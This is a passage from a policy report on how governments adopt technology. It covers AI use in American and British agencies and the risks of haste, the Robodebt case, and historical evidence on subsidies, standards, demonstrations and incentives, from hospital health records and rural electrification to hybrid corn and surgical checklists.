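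This conclusion depends on early experience remaining useful. Skill in writing instructions for a 2025 chatbot may not be much use in 2028, but well-organized data, staff who can test a system, and sensible contracts probably will still be useful. Agencies could develop most of these by using simple AI tools, and some without using AI.

Vaintrob warns that adopting AI has risks of its own. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could quietly influence its decisions or access sensitive data, and dependence on AI companies could make them harder to regulate. Agencies might also deploy unreliable systems where errors are catastrophic, such as in the military. Rival countries might see American adoption as a threat and hurry their own. Even steady adoption could backfire if officials became so used to AI that they stopped noticing the risks. She therefore wants to judge each measure separately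 and start with those that make adoption both faster and safer.

### What has happened since her essay?

Vaintrob's evidence from early 2025 included a survey in which public-sector professionals used AI less than most Americans did. That is no longer true of the Pentagon. About two-thirds of its staff used the department's AI platform in one week, while 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at all in the third quarter of 2026. Civilian agencies have also moved faster than she feared, at least in buying chatbots.

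Her concern about expertise looks stronger now, because AI hiring has fallen while AI use has grown. Agencies also document safeguards poorly. Brookings found that more than 85% of the "high-impact" uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

This looks like a mild form of the rushed adoption she described, except that no crisis set it off. The pressure came from successive administrations that wanted more AI and, lately, fewer staff. There is still no good example of a crisis causing rushed adoption of AI, so that part of her argument remains a forecast.

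Two of her warnings, about arms races and dependence, already have some support. The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow down AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to Graham. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee describes the British public sector as relying on a few large suppliers, and finds the government too comfortable with this. But a government can also act against a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute that included the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Brookings, no American company had received that label before.

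### When is it right to be slow?

A government department has duties that most companies don't. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays benefits to around 23 million people, holds a lot of sensitive information about them, and must follow the law in each case. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, found valuable experiments there but said that innovation "cannot compromise" those responsibilities. It also found that the department had more to do before staff would feel confident trying new things within clear limits.

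One such duty is to treat people equally. Since 2022 the department has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, the model is reportedly three times as good at finding risky claims as manual sampling, but auditors noted growing concern about its fairness. A bank could accept a model that wrongly delayed some groups more than others if it saved enough money, at least until a regulator objected. Rejected customers could also try another bank, whereas people claiming a state benefit have no other provider. The model has saved £4.4 million so far, compared with £9.5 billion in benefit overpayments in 2024–25 alone, so there is time to examine its errors properly.

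Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known warning. From 2015 the welfare agency compared what people had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. It often divided the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year, correctly reported no income and received benefits, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. The agency would then demand money back, and the recipient would have to prove that they didn't owe it, perhaps with payslips from years before.

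The government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission found that departmental lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging didn't fit the law. A similar disaster over childcare benefits helped bring down the Dutch government.

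Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, so a better model would not have prevented it. A longer approval process might not have helped either, since officials went ahead despite the legal warning. The scheme lacked officials willing to act on legal advice, a person to investigate each case before the agency demanded money, and a quick way to stop when complaints began. It supports Vaintrob's fear of haste as much as caution, because the promise of large savings helped to push it through.

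The case for slowness is therefore strongest where a system affects someone's money, liberty or legal rights. It is weaker for a tool that gives officials a forecast or finds flaws in their software, since nobody loses a benefit if the tool is wrong and a person checks it. But a tool that only advises can still shape a decision. American agencies now have to treat a use of AI as high-impact only if the AI is the "principal basis" for an outcome. The previous rule also covered AI that significantly influenced one. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including machine learning that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. Agents there may still make every decision, but the software can affect which threats they look at first.

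## Did subsidies, rules and shared standards speed up adoption in the past?

Governments sometimes also try to speed up adoption by other organizations. In 2008, 9.4% of US hospitals had electronic health records. By 2015, after the federal government had begun paying hospitals to install them, 83.8% did, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The payments probably account for about half of that rise. But doctors disliked the software, and many hospitals still couldn't exchange records with each other.

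Public lenders helped bring electricity to American farms, a nonprofit gave away certificates used to encrypt web traffic, committees agreed on a standard size for shipping containers, and donors promised to buy a vaccine. The evidence that these measures caused adoption is much stronger for some than for others.

### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009. Hospitals and doctors could claim payments if they used a certified records system in ways that counted as "meaningful use." From 2015, clinicians who didn't take part lost some income from the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*.

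A program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records excluded some of them, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, which gave researchers a comparison group. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports a study by Julia Adler-Milstein and a Harvard colleague that compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones.

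| | Adoption per year before the payments | Adoption per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |
| Difference | | | 7.8 |

Over five years, 7.8 points a year adds up to 39 points, so without the program, adoption in 2015 would have been about 45% instead of 84%. Growing at only 6.4 points a year, hospitals would have needed another six years to reach 84%.

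The ineligible hospitals had hardly started adopting, while the eligible ones may have been reaching the steep part of the S-shaped curve anyway, so the comparison may overstate the program's effect. But the curve can't explain all of the eligible hospitals' growth. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, yearly growth is *b* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that has adopted and *b* is a constant. Growth of 3.2 points at a share of 9.4% implies a *b* of about 0.38. Growth would then peak at *b*/4, or between 9 and 10 points a year, which is less than the 14.2 points a year that eligible hospitals averaged.

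Hospitals received about $21 billion, or roughly $5 million for each eligible hospital in the study. Since many would have bought a system anyway, each additional adopter by 2015 cost more than $12 million. Adler-Milstein said the money might not feel well spent yet, but expected that it would in a decade.

### What the hospitals' records achieved

Hospitals could earn the money without changing much. The first stage required them to use electronic orders for 30% of eligible patients. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* notes that 98% of hospitals took part, but that some observers called the program "check the box" because it rewarded processes, such as collecting data and counting messages, that had little to do with how clinicians worked. Testers certified each product before hospitals installed it, but the program's checks after installation were never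 effective, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

Doctors rated the resulting systems poorly. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, 870 physicians gave their systems an average usability score of 45.9 out of 100, a grade of F. That score is in the bottom 9% of scores from more than 1,300 studies in other industries.

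Evidence that electronic records helped patients is mixed. Digital Commerce 360 reports a study of more than 3,000 hospitals between 2008 and 2013. Hospitals with more digital capabilities had higher death rates at first, but the rates fell as hospitals learned to use the systems and added functions. This pattern resembles the early losses in old factories that installed AI. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* describes fairly strong evidence that electronic records make care safer. But researchers haven't found that meeting the government's threshold changed spending per patient or hospitals' operating margins.

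Hospitals took longer to start exchanging electronic records than to install the systems that hold them. A hospital can use a new system on its own, but it can't receive a patient's file unless the other hospital sends it in a usable form. Congress passed a second law, the 21st Century Cures Act, partly to stop organizations from blocking information. Barker, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*, found that 23% of hospitals could find, send, receive and integrate outside records in 2014, and that 70% did so at least sometimes in 2023. Only 16% of office-based physicians did all four in 2021. Barker and colleagues work for the federal office that oversees health IT, and their figures describe a trend without a comparison group. *Health Information Network Participation Profiles and Patient-Reported Discharge Information*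 points out that clinicians don't necessarily use outside records during care, even when the records are available.

### Lending farmers the cost of a power line

Fewer than 10% of American farm households had electricity in 1930, but nearly all had it by 1960 (Lewis and Severnini, 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*). The technology was already old in 1930. Farms lagged because a mile of line could serve only a few homes in farm country, compared with dozens in a town. In 1914, farmers in Yellow Medicine County, Minnesota, formed a cooperative that soon brought power to 26 farms, but they had to pay for all the equipment themselves, including the poles (MinnPost, 2017, *Power to the farmer*).

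President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration on 11 May 1935. It made low-interest loans to cooperatives, which built the lines and helped farmers wire their homes. For illustration, suppose a mile of line cost $1,500 and served three farms. Each farm's share would be $500, which few families could afford to pay at once during the Depression. With a 20-year loan at 3% interest, each farm would instead pay $2.77 a month, so a loan can make a technology affordable without lowering its price.

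*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that the number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years. Loans for rural electrification raised crop output and productivity, and helped prevent declines in land values. The study compared the same counties before and after the loans arrived, so permanent differences between rich and poor counties couldn't distort the result. But this method can't fully exclude the possibility that counties where farmers had organized a cooperative were also recovering for other reasons.

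Lewis and Severnini based their comparison on the historical spread of the power grid. In the short run, electrification increased farm employment, the farm population and rural property values, but it did little for the rest of the local economy. They estimate that the benefits exceeded the costs. Unlike the payments to hospitals, the money came as loans that the government expected borrowers to repay.

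Recent programs in poorer countries have shown smaller benefits. Auth reports in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact* that researchers who randomly chose where to extend the grid in rural Kenya found no economically meaningful effects 5 to 15 months after connection. She argues that this is too soon to judge, and points to larger long-run effects in the United States. She may be right, but a connection is worth more to a farmer who can afford a pump or a milking machine. The Kenyan result is a reason not to use the number of connections as a measure of benefits.

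### Giving away encryption

HTTPS is the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages over an encrypted connection, so that no one else on the network can read or alter the data. To use it, a website needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and had to install a new one when it expired.

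Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server can request, install and renew them automatically. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it. Chrome fetched between 30% and 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015, and between 72% and 95% in 2019. Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018. The federal payments to hospitals were about 7,000 times that amount.

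Let's Encrypt mainly affected the many small sites that few people visit, and it wasn't directly responsible for most of the rise in encrypted traffic. Its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because the busiest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere. About half of the domain names with its certificates got them through an add-on for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies often provide, so the owner of a small site may have adopted encryption without ever hearing of it.

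Browser makers and search engines were also pressing sites to encrypt. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014. In January 2017 Chrome started to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed popular throughout, and their counts give some idea of the timing.

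| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | 0 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

Nearly 6,000 of these sites had begun to encrypt before Let's Encrypt had many users among them. The largest fall came in the year after Chrome's first warnings, when other authorities were gaining customers too. Three-quarters of the long-popular sites that now use Let's Encrypt previously had a certificate from another authority, so for them it mainly saved money. No group of websites faced the warnings without access to free certificates, or the reverse, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed. The warnings and the free certificates probably helped each other. A warning is more useful if the site's owner can fix the problem for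 free, and browser makers would have found it harder to justify punishing small sites for not buying a $178 product.

Two earlier attempts suggest why Let's Encrypt succeeded. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to revoke them and didn't automate the whole process. DANE, a rival system for proving a website's identity, became a published standard in 2012. Websites and browser makers each had no reason to adopt it until the other did, and no major browser ever supported it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by getting an established authority to vouch for its certificates, so existing browsers accepted them from the first day. The move to quantum-resistant encryption is harder in this respect, because both ends of a connection have to change.

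### Agreeing on the size of a box

The shipping container had the same two-sided problem on a larger scale. In April 1956 the American trucking company owner Malcom McLean sent 58 metal boxes by ship from Newark to Houston. Cranes lifted each box aboard, so dockworkers didn't have to load its contents piece by piece. Loading cost less than 16 cents a ton, compared with almost $6 for loose cargo.

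Despite this large saving, containers were slow to spread because one company's box didn't fit another's ships, cranes or trucks. McLean's company used 35-foot containers, while Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot ones. Each length suited its owner's routes. An American committee began work on common sizes in 1958, and the International Organization for Standardization followed in 1961. The engineers also had to agree on how strong the boxes should be and how cranes would grip the corners. In 1963 McLean's company let others use its patented corner fittings, which removed one obstacle. The main international standards were in place by 1970. They included lengths of 20 and 40 feet, so neither company's existing containers matched the standard sizes.

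Ports had to rebuild at the same time. They needed heavy cranes, deep water and acres of open land instead of narrow piers and warehouses. They also needed agreements with dockworkers whose jobs would disappear. A union ban left the new container terminal at Tilbury, near London, largely idle until 1970. Many old docks never adapted, and the traffic moved to places with more room.

Roughly 1% of countries had a container port in 1966, and almost 90% did by 1983. In *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015) used these differences in timing to estimate how containers affected trade between 1962 and 1990. They also compared products that fit in a container with products that don't. If a country's trade in machine parts grows after its container port opens but its trade in iron ore doesn't, the port is a better explanation than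 general prosperity. The estimated effects were large and built up over time.

This is good evidence about containers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the standards. International container services had started to spread by 1966, while the committees were still arguing over details. Shipping lines may have invested because they expected an agreement, but their investment may also have pushed the committees to agree. Without a standard, a few large companies might have imposed their own sizes, as sometimes happens with software. Still, the main standards came fourteen years after the first voyage, which shows that users can take a long time to agree on the details of a technology even when it is clearly better.

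### Promising to buy a vaccine

Sometimes adoption is slow because manufacturers are reluctant to invest. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries in the mid-2000s. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries couldn't afford it. Manufacturers hesitated to build factories for customers who might later push the price down to the cost of production.

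In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an *advance market commitment*, a binding promise to subsidize a product if someone supplies it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped develop the design, explain it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Vaccine manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. Each firm's share of the fund matched the share it promised to supply of the 200 million doses needed each year. A firm that promised 10% of the doses, for example, received 10% of the fund, paid as a top-up on its first sales.

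Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which is 15% of 200 million, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this top-up covered the first 64 million of the 300 million doses each would supply over ten years. Each firm earned $7 a dose on those and at most $3.50 on the rest. Because the subsidy depended on promised capacity, a firm couldn't collect the whole fund by selling slowly from a small factory.

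By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the pneumococcal vaccine, and by 2018 it reached nearly half of their children. Kremer and colleagues compared its spread with that of the rotavirus vaccine. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance commitment. Its coverage in eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If it had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

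The comparison uses only one other vaccine, which targets a different disease. Coverage is also measured relative to world coverage, so slow adoption in richer countries makes the program look better. Kremer and colleagues concede that they lack a valid counterfactual for the program as a whole. They argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that the commitment was worthwhile if it had even a small chance of speeding up adoption. But donors could have spent $1.5 billion on ordinary purchases of the same vaccine, and the argument doesn't show that the commitment worked better than that would have.

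*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), is much less favorable. MSF calculates that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines in development. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Prices also fell little until the Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country, joined in 2020.

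The two sides disagree mainly about price. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research, and *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The evaluation did find that manufacturers expanded supply and that countries adopted the vaccine faster, though it says demand could plausibly have been high anyway. On price, Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one firm would probably have taken part for less, but they calculate that offering $2 instead of $3.50 would have been a mistake if it carried even a 4% risk of both firms refusing. The 4% figure depends on how else the donors would have spent the savings. MSF's complaint that manufacturers never had to reveal their costs is still fair, because the donors were guessing how much they needed to pay.

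### Measures that failed

Famous successes like the shipping container are a selected sample, so they are weak evidence of how often subsidies and standards work. Historians study the container because it changed the world, and they have written few histories of designs that nobody adopted. Failures are also harder to find because an agency that drops an unsuccessful program has little reason to commission a study of it.

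The US government tried and failed to speed up adoption of a computer networking standard by mandating it. The standard, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), was a set of rules that international committees designed in the 1980s to let different manufacturers' computers communicate. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network systems. But TCP/IP, the set of rules behind the internet, already worked, came with many computers and had far more users. The mandate covered only purchases, so an agency could buy OSI software and keep using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

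An earlier mandate had helped TCP/IP itself. The Defense Department told everyone on its research network, the ARPANET, to switch to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. The department ran the network and could disconnect any computer that didn't comply. A few hundred computers had to change, and they all had to exchange data with each other, whereas the agencies that bought OSI in 1990 had nobody to use it with.

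### When a rule produces use only on paper

Each successful measure dealt with the obstacle that mattered most to the people who had to act, and left others in place.

| Measure | Obstacle removed | Obstacle left |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to hospitals | The cost of buying a system | Awkward software and little reason to share records |
| Loans for rural power lines | A large bill at the start | The cost of appliances and farm machinery |
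| Free, automatic certificates | The price and the manual work | Dishonest websites, which can get certificates too |
| Container standards | Boxes that fit only one company's equipment | Old ports and dockworkers' fear for their jobs |
| The vaccine commitment | Manufacturers' doubts about future sales | Poor demand forecasts and weak price competition |

A rule that requires adoption is fairly safe when adoption alone produces the benefit. Once a website has a working certificate, every visitor's connection is encrypted, whether or not the owner cares. A hospital, by contrast, gains from electronic health records only if it also invests in training and new ways of working, and some of the gain depends on other hospitals. The government paid for adoption, which was the easiest part to count, and hospitals sensibly responded by adopting systems. They received the same payment whether the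 system they bought was good or poor.

*Do Electronic Health Records Affect Quality of Care?* argues that earlier research gave mixed results because it measured investment or adoption instead of actual use. People who design subsidies can make the same mistake by paying for adoption. A program for hospitals could have held back some of the money until a doctor at a second hospital had opened a transferred record and found it usable. This would have been slower and harder to audit, and hospitals with uncooperative neighbors would have complained, but no hospital could have earned that money just by installing the software.

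## Did teaching, demonstration and changed incentives speed up adoption in the past?

A subsidy doesn't help much if people doubt that a technology works or expect to lose by using it. When hybrid corn reached American farms in the 1920s and 1930s, seed companies and the government worked hard to persuade farmers to try it. Researchers still disagree about how much the persuasion mattered.

### Profit, neighbors and hybrid corn

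Hybrid corn, bred by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn, but seed saved from the crop does badly, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. Hybrids covered 0.7% of Iowa's corn land in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943 (Sutch, *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, 2011). Some parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach 10% until after 1948 (Griliches, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, 1960).

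For most of that time, until the mid-1940s, southern farmers had no good hybrids to plant. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season may not suit Georgia's, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Seed companies went first to places with a lot of corn land, where they expected to sell the most, but public research stations sometimes changed that order. In his dissertation, Griliches credits one breeder at Florida's station with getting hybrids to a district there before any neighboring district had them.

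Even after hybrid seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster in some areas than in others. Griliches measured the speed of adoption by the slope of the logistic curve and tried to explain it by how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so farms with higher yields gained more bushels per acre. If hybrids yield 20% more, a farm that harvests 50 bushels an acre gains 10 bushels an acre, while one that harvests 20 gains 4. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total. The usual yield before hybrids and the acres of corn per farm together explained between 61% and 69% of the variation in speed, depending on the units and the form of the equation.

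In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found that some farmers around two small towns started using hybrid seed at least ten years before others. Farmers had usually first heard about the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbors who persuaded them to try it. Differences in profitability between regions can't explain a ten-year gap between farmers in the same community.

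Griliches accepted that personality, education and social standing might determine who adopts first within a community, but he argued that these differences mostly cancel out in comparisons between whole regions. When he added an index of living standards to his equations, it explained nothing further, though he admitted that poor people and poor corn land occurred together so often that their effects were hard to separate.

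His explanation also depends on information more than it first appears to. Farmers doubted the new seed and almost always planted only part of their land with it the first time. A larger gain shows up sooner in such a trial, so a high profit could speed up adoption partly by making the evidence clearer. If so, a good demonstration might help most where the gain is real but hard to see.

### Was hybrid corn profitable from the start?

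Sutch argues that the first adopters had little financial reason to switch. Griliches had assumed that hybrid corn yielded 15% to 20% more, but the average advantage in Iowa's field tests from 1926 to 1933 was 9.3%, or less than 4 extra bushels an acre on a typical farm. The seed cost about $2 an acre and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1932, so a farmer needed more than 6 extra bushels an acre to recover the cost.

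That was the price at the bottom of the Depression. At the late-1920s price of 80 cents a bushel, 2.5 extra bushels an acre would have covered the $2 an acre for seed. Sutch's calculation is good evidence that hybrids were a poor buy in the worst years, but it doesn't refute Griliches's comparison of regions, which runs into the 1950s.

Sutch points to an unusually strong sales campaign to explain why early adopters switched if yields alone didn't justify it. Henry A. Wallace had founded the leading hybrid seed company before he became secretary of agriculture in 1933. His department announced yields "up to 35 percent" higher in its 1936 yearbook, which members of Congress distributed widely to farmers.

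The company's salesmen also demonstrated their seed by giving a farmer enough for half of his corn land for free. At harvest, the company took half of the extra crop that its seed produced. The farmer risked very little money and could compare the two kinds of corn in his own fields. The company usually made the offer to only one farmer on each lane, hoping the neighbors would notice. Even so, it often took several years to convince a farmer that the higher yields weren't a fluke.

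A severe drought in 1936 demonstrated the advantage of hybrids more dramatically. The president of another seed company later recalled that hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa that year. He had an interest in saying so, but adoption did jump in 1937, by 22 percentage points in Illinois.

Meyers and Rhode (2019), in *Exploring the Causes Driving Hybrid Corn Adoption from 1933 to 1955*, tested the drought's effect using more detailed local data that they recovered from Griliches's papers. They found that drought did speed up adoption, but only several years later. Farmers who had just lost a crop may have wanted better seed but been unable to afford it. In the late 1930s, hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary seed.

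### What did extension agents add?

The government also paid people to teach farmers. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 created a national extension service, a partnership among the Department of Agriculture, state universities and local governments (*Extension Faces Challenges Entering Its Second Century*, Wang, 2014). Its agents worked in most counties and showed farmers how to use university research.

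There is little evidence that extension agents contributed to the success of hybrid corn. Griliches thought that their efforts might have affected how fast farmers accepted the seed, but said there were no data to test this. The evidence that agents helped is stronger for farming as a whole. Before 1914, farms close to a research station benefited more from its work than distant ones did, and much of that advantage disappeared after agents reached most counties. Estimates of the financial return on extension are also high. But the agents arrived along with many other changes in farming, and nobody assigned them to counties at random.

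### Whom to teach first

An extension service can't train every farmer, so it has to choose which ones to train first. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on this choice in 200 villages in Malawi. The researchers wanted to spread pit planting, in which farmers plant in small pits that hold water.

The best choice of whom to train depends on how many people someone must hear from before adopting a technique. Suppose an agent trains two farmers, each of whom has ten friends. If hearing from one person is enough, the agent should pick two farmers with different friends, because all twenty friends will then adopt the technique. But if people need to hear from two others, none of those twenty will adopt it, because each will have heard from only one. In that case, the agent should pick two farmers with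 the same ten friends, who will all hear about the technique from both farmers and adopt it.

The researchers collected data on social ties in the villages and used models of both kinds to choose whom to train. J-PAL's *Making Networks Work for Policy*, a summary from a research center specializing in randomized trials, also describes a cheaper version that used where people lived as a substitute for data on whom they knew. In the comparison villages, the extension worker chose whom to train.

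Over three years, choosing farmers by their position in the network raised adoption by 3 to 4 percentage points more than letting the extension worker choose. The results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. The extension workers' choices were a demanding comparison because the workers could consider who was eager to try new things and whom the village trusted, which the models did not include. The gain was modest, and achieving it required surveying the villages.

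### Teaching managers

Adopting a new practice in a factory may mean changing how the whole plant works, which is harder to try out than a new seed on one field. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) tested whether advice helps with such changes by offering free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Consultants diagnosed problems at both the treated and control plants, but helped only the treated plants fix them.

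In the published version, Bloom and colleagues report that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year and that the treated firms had opened more plants within three years. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, adds that quality defects fell by about a third and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant at a reduced rate. At the full price of around $250,000, it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

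The diagnosis alone did much less. Firms that received only a diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, even though the consultants had just told them what was wrong.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* suggests that firms hadn't already bought the advice, despite it being a good investment, mainly because they lacked information, though it calls the evidence for this speculative. Managers knew about simple practices, such as recording defects, but didn't believe that they would raise profits. They had often never heard of the less common ones. Firms in the startup experiment described earlier similarly gained from seeing how others used AI. Competition among the Indian firms didn't solve the problem, because well-run firms couldn't grow quickly enough to drive out the others.

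The experiment's main weakness is its small sample. It covered only 17 firms, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Random assignment prevents the researchers from favoring promising firms, but with so few firms, one or two unusual cases can still shift the average. The estimate rose from 11% in the paper's 2011 draft to 17% in the published version.

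When members of the team returned nine years later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still clearly ahead of the control plants. The plants had often dropped practices because a manager had left or the directors had no time for them.

### Training trips and new machines in postwar Italy

The Productivity Program, which the United States ran in the 1950s as part of the Marshall Plan, provides better evidence on persistence. It paid for European managers to visit American firms and learn how they worked, and it offered subsidized loans for advanced American machines.

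Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied the program's effects in Italy. An unexpected budget cut had excluded some of the 6,065 originally eligible firms in five regions, so she could compare them with the firms that took part.

Firms that sent managers to America performed better than the excluded firms for at least fifteen years. Firms that got new machines also did better, but their gains leveled off. A plausible reason for the difference is that a machine is at its best when it is new, while a manager who has learned to measure and correct problems can apply that skill to later equipment. Machines and training together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects.

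Because this wasn't a randomized experiment, the comparison is fair only if the firms affected by the cut would otherwise have done about as well as the rest. That assumption is more believable than the one needed to compare volunteers with firms that never showed interest. Giorcelli's later study of four countries, *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, found that participating firms reported productivity gains of 5% to 10% a year, but self-reported gains deserve less weight than her earlier comparison.

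### When the firm gains and the worker loses

In the soccer-ball workshops of Sialkot, Pakistan, unlike in the earlier cases, the person who needed persuading was not the one who would benefit. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die, or cutting tool, that got more panels out of each sheet of material (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). The savings were modest, but profits averaged only about 8% of sales. If a firm had sales of $100 and a profit of $8, saving $1 of material would raise its profit by an eighth.

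The researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, reports that one group received the die, a blueprint, a 30-minute demonstration and an offer to trade in its old technology for the new one. A second group received the die's value in cash, and the third received nothing. After 15 months, few firms were using the die, even though it would have benefited nearly all of them.

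The likely reason was how firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least at first. A cutter who works 10% more slowly earns 10% less that day, while the owner keeps the savings on material. The cutter may well give a discouraging answer if the owner asks whether the die is any good.

Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. At some of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die. The payment was small for the firm, and it significantly increased adoption.

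The payment's effect supports the explanation, but the payment both made up for lost wages and let the owner see a working die, which may have corrected what he had heard about it. The second experiment involved only a few dozen firms, so the estimate of how much the payment helped is less certain than the finding that it helped.

Any owner could have offered the same payment, yet almost none did, which is odd if the problem was really so cheap to fix. Perhaps they didn't realize that the workers' pay was the obstacle, or they thought that changing pay for one tool would lead workers to make demands over other tools.

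### The surgical checklist

In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to use during operations. In the first study across several hospitals, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients once the hospitals began using it, and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. A checklist costs almost nothing to copy, and hospitals around the world rapidly adopted it.

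The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. Across 101 hospitals, the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate, 0.71% beforehand, did not change significantly, and no other outcome improved either.

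Bad luck is not a good explanation for the Ontario result, because the study covered more than 100,000 operations in each period. Ignoring differences between hospitals, that gives about an 80% chance of detecting a one-seventh fall in deaths, and the earlier study had reported a fall of nearly half. Ontario's checklists may have had a small benefit that the study missed, but almost certainly not one as large as the earlier study's.

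One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* quotes an editorial in which Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted it. Observers had already debated whether the first results came from the list itself or from an accompanying change in culture, such as nurses feeling free to speak up. A mandate can spread the list in a few months, but it can't force surgeons to listen to the rest of the team.

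Another explanation is that three months was too short. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* describes an earlier program that also used a checklist, in that case to prevent infections from catheters. Infections had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It compared hospitals before and after the checklist, so any other improvement in the same period would look like an effect of the checklist. The Ontario study had the same weakness but found no benefit. In a response published by Longwoods, people who had trained Canadian hospitals to use the checklist objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions, and feared that publishing the study would harm patients.

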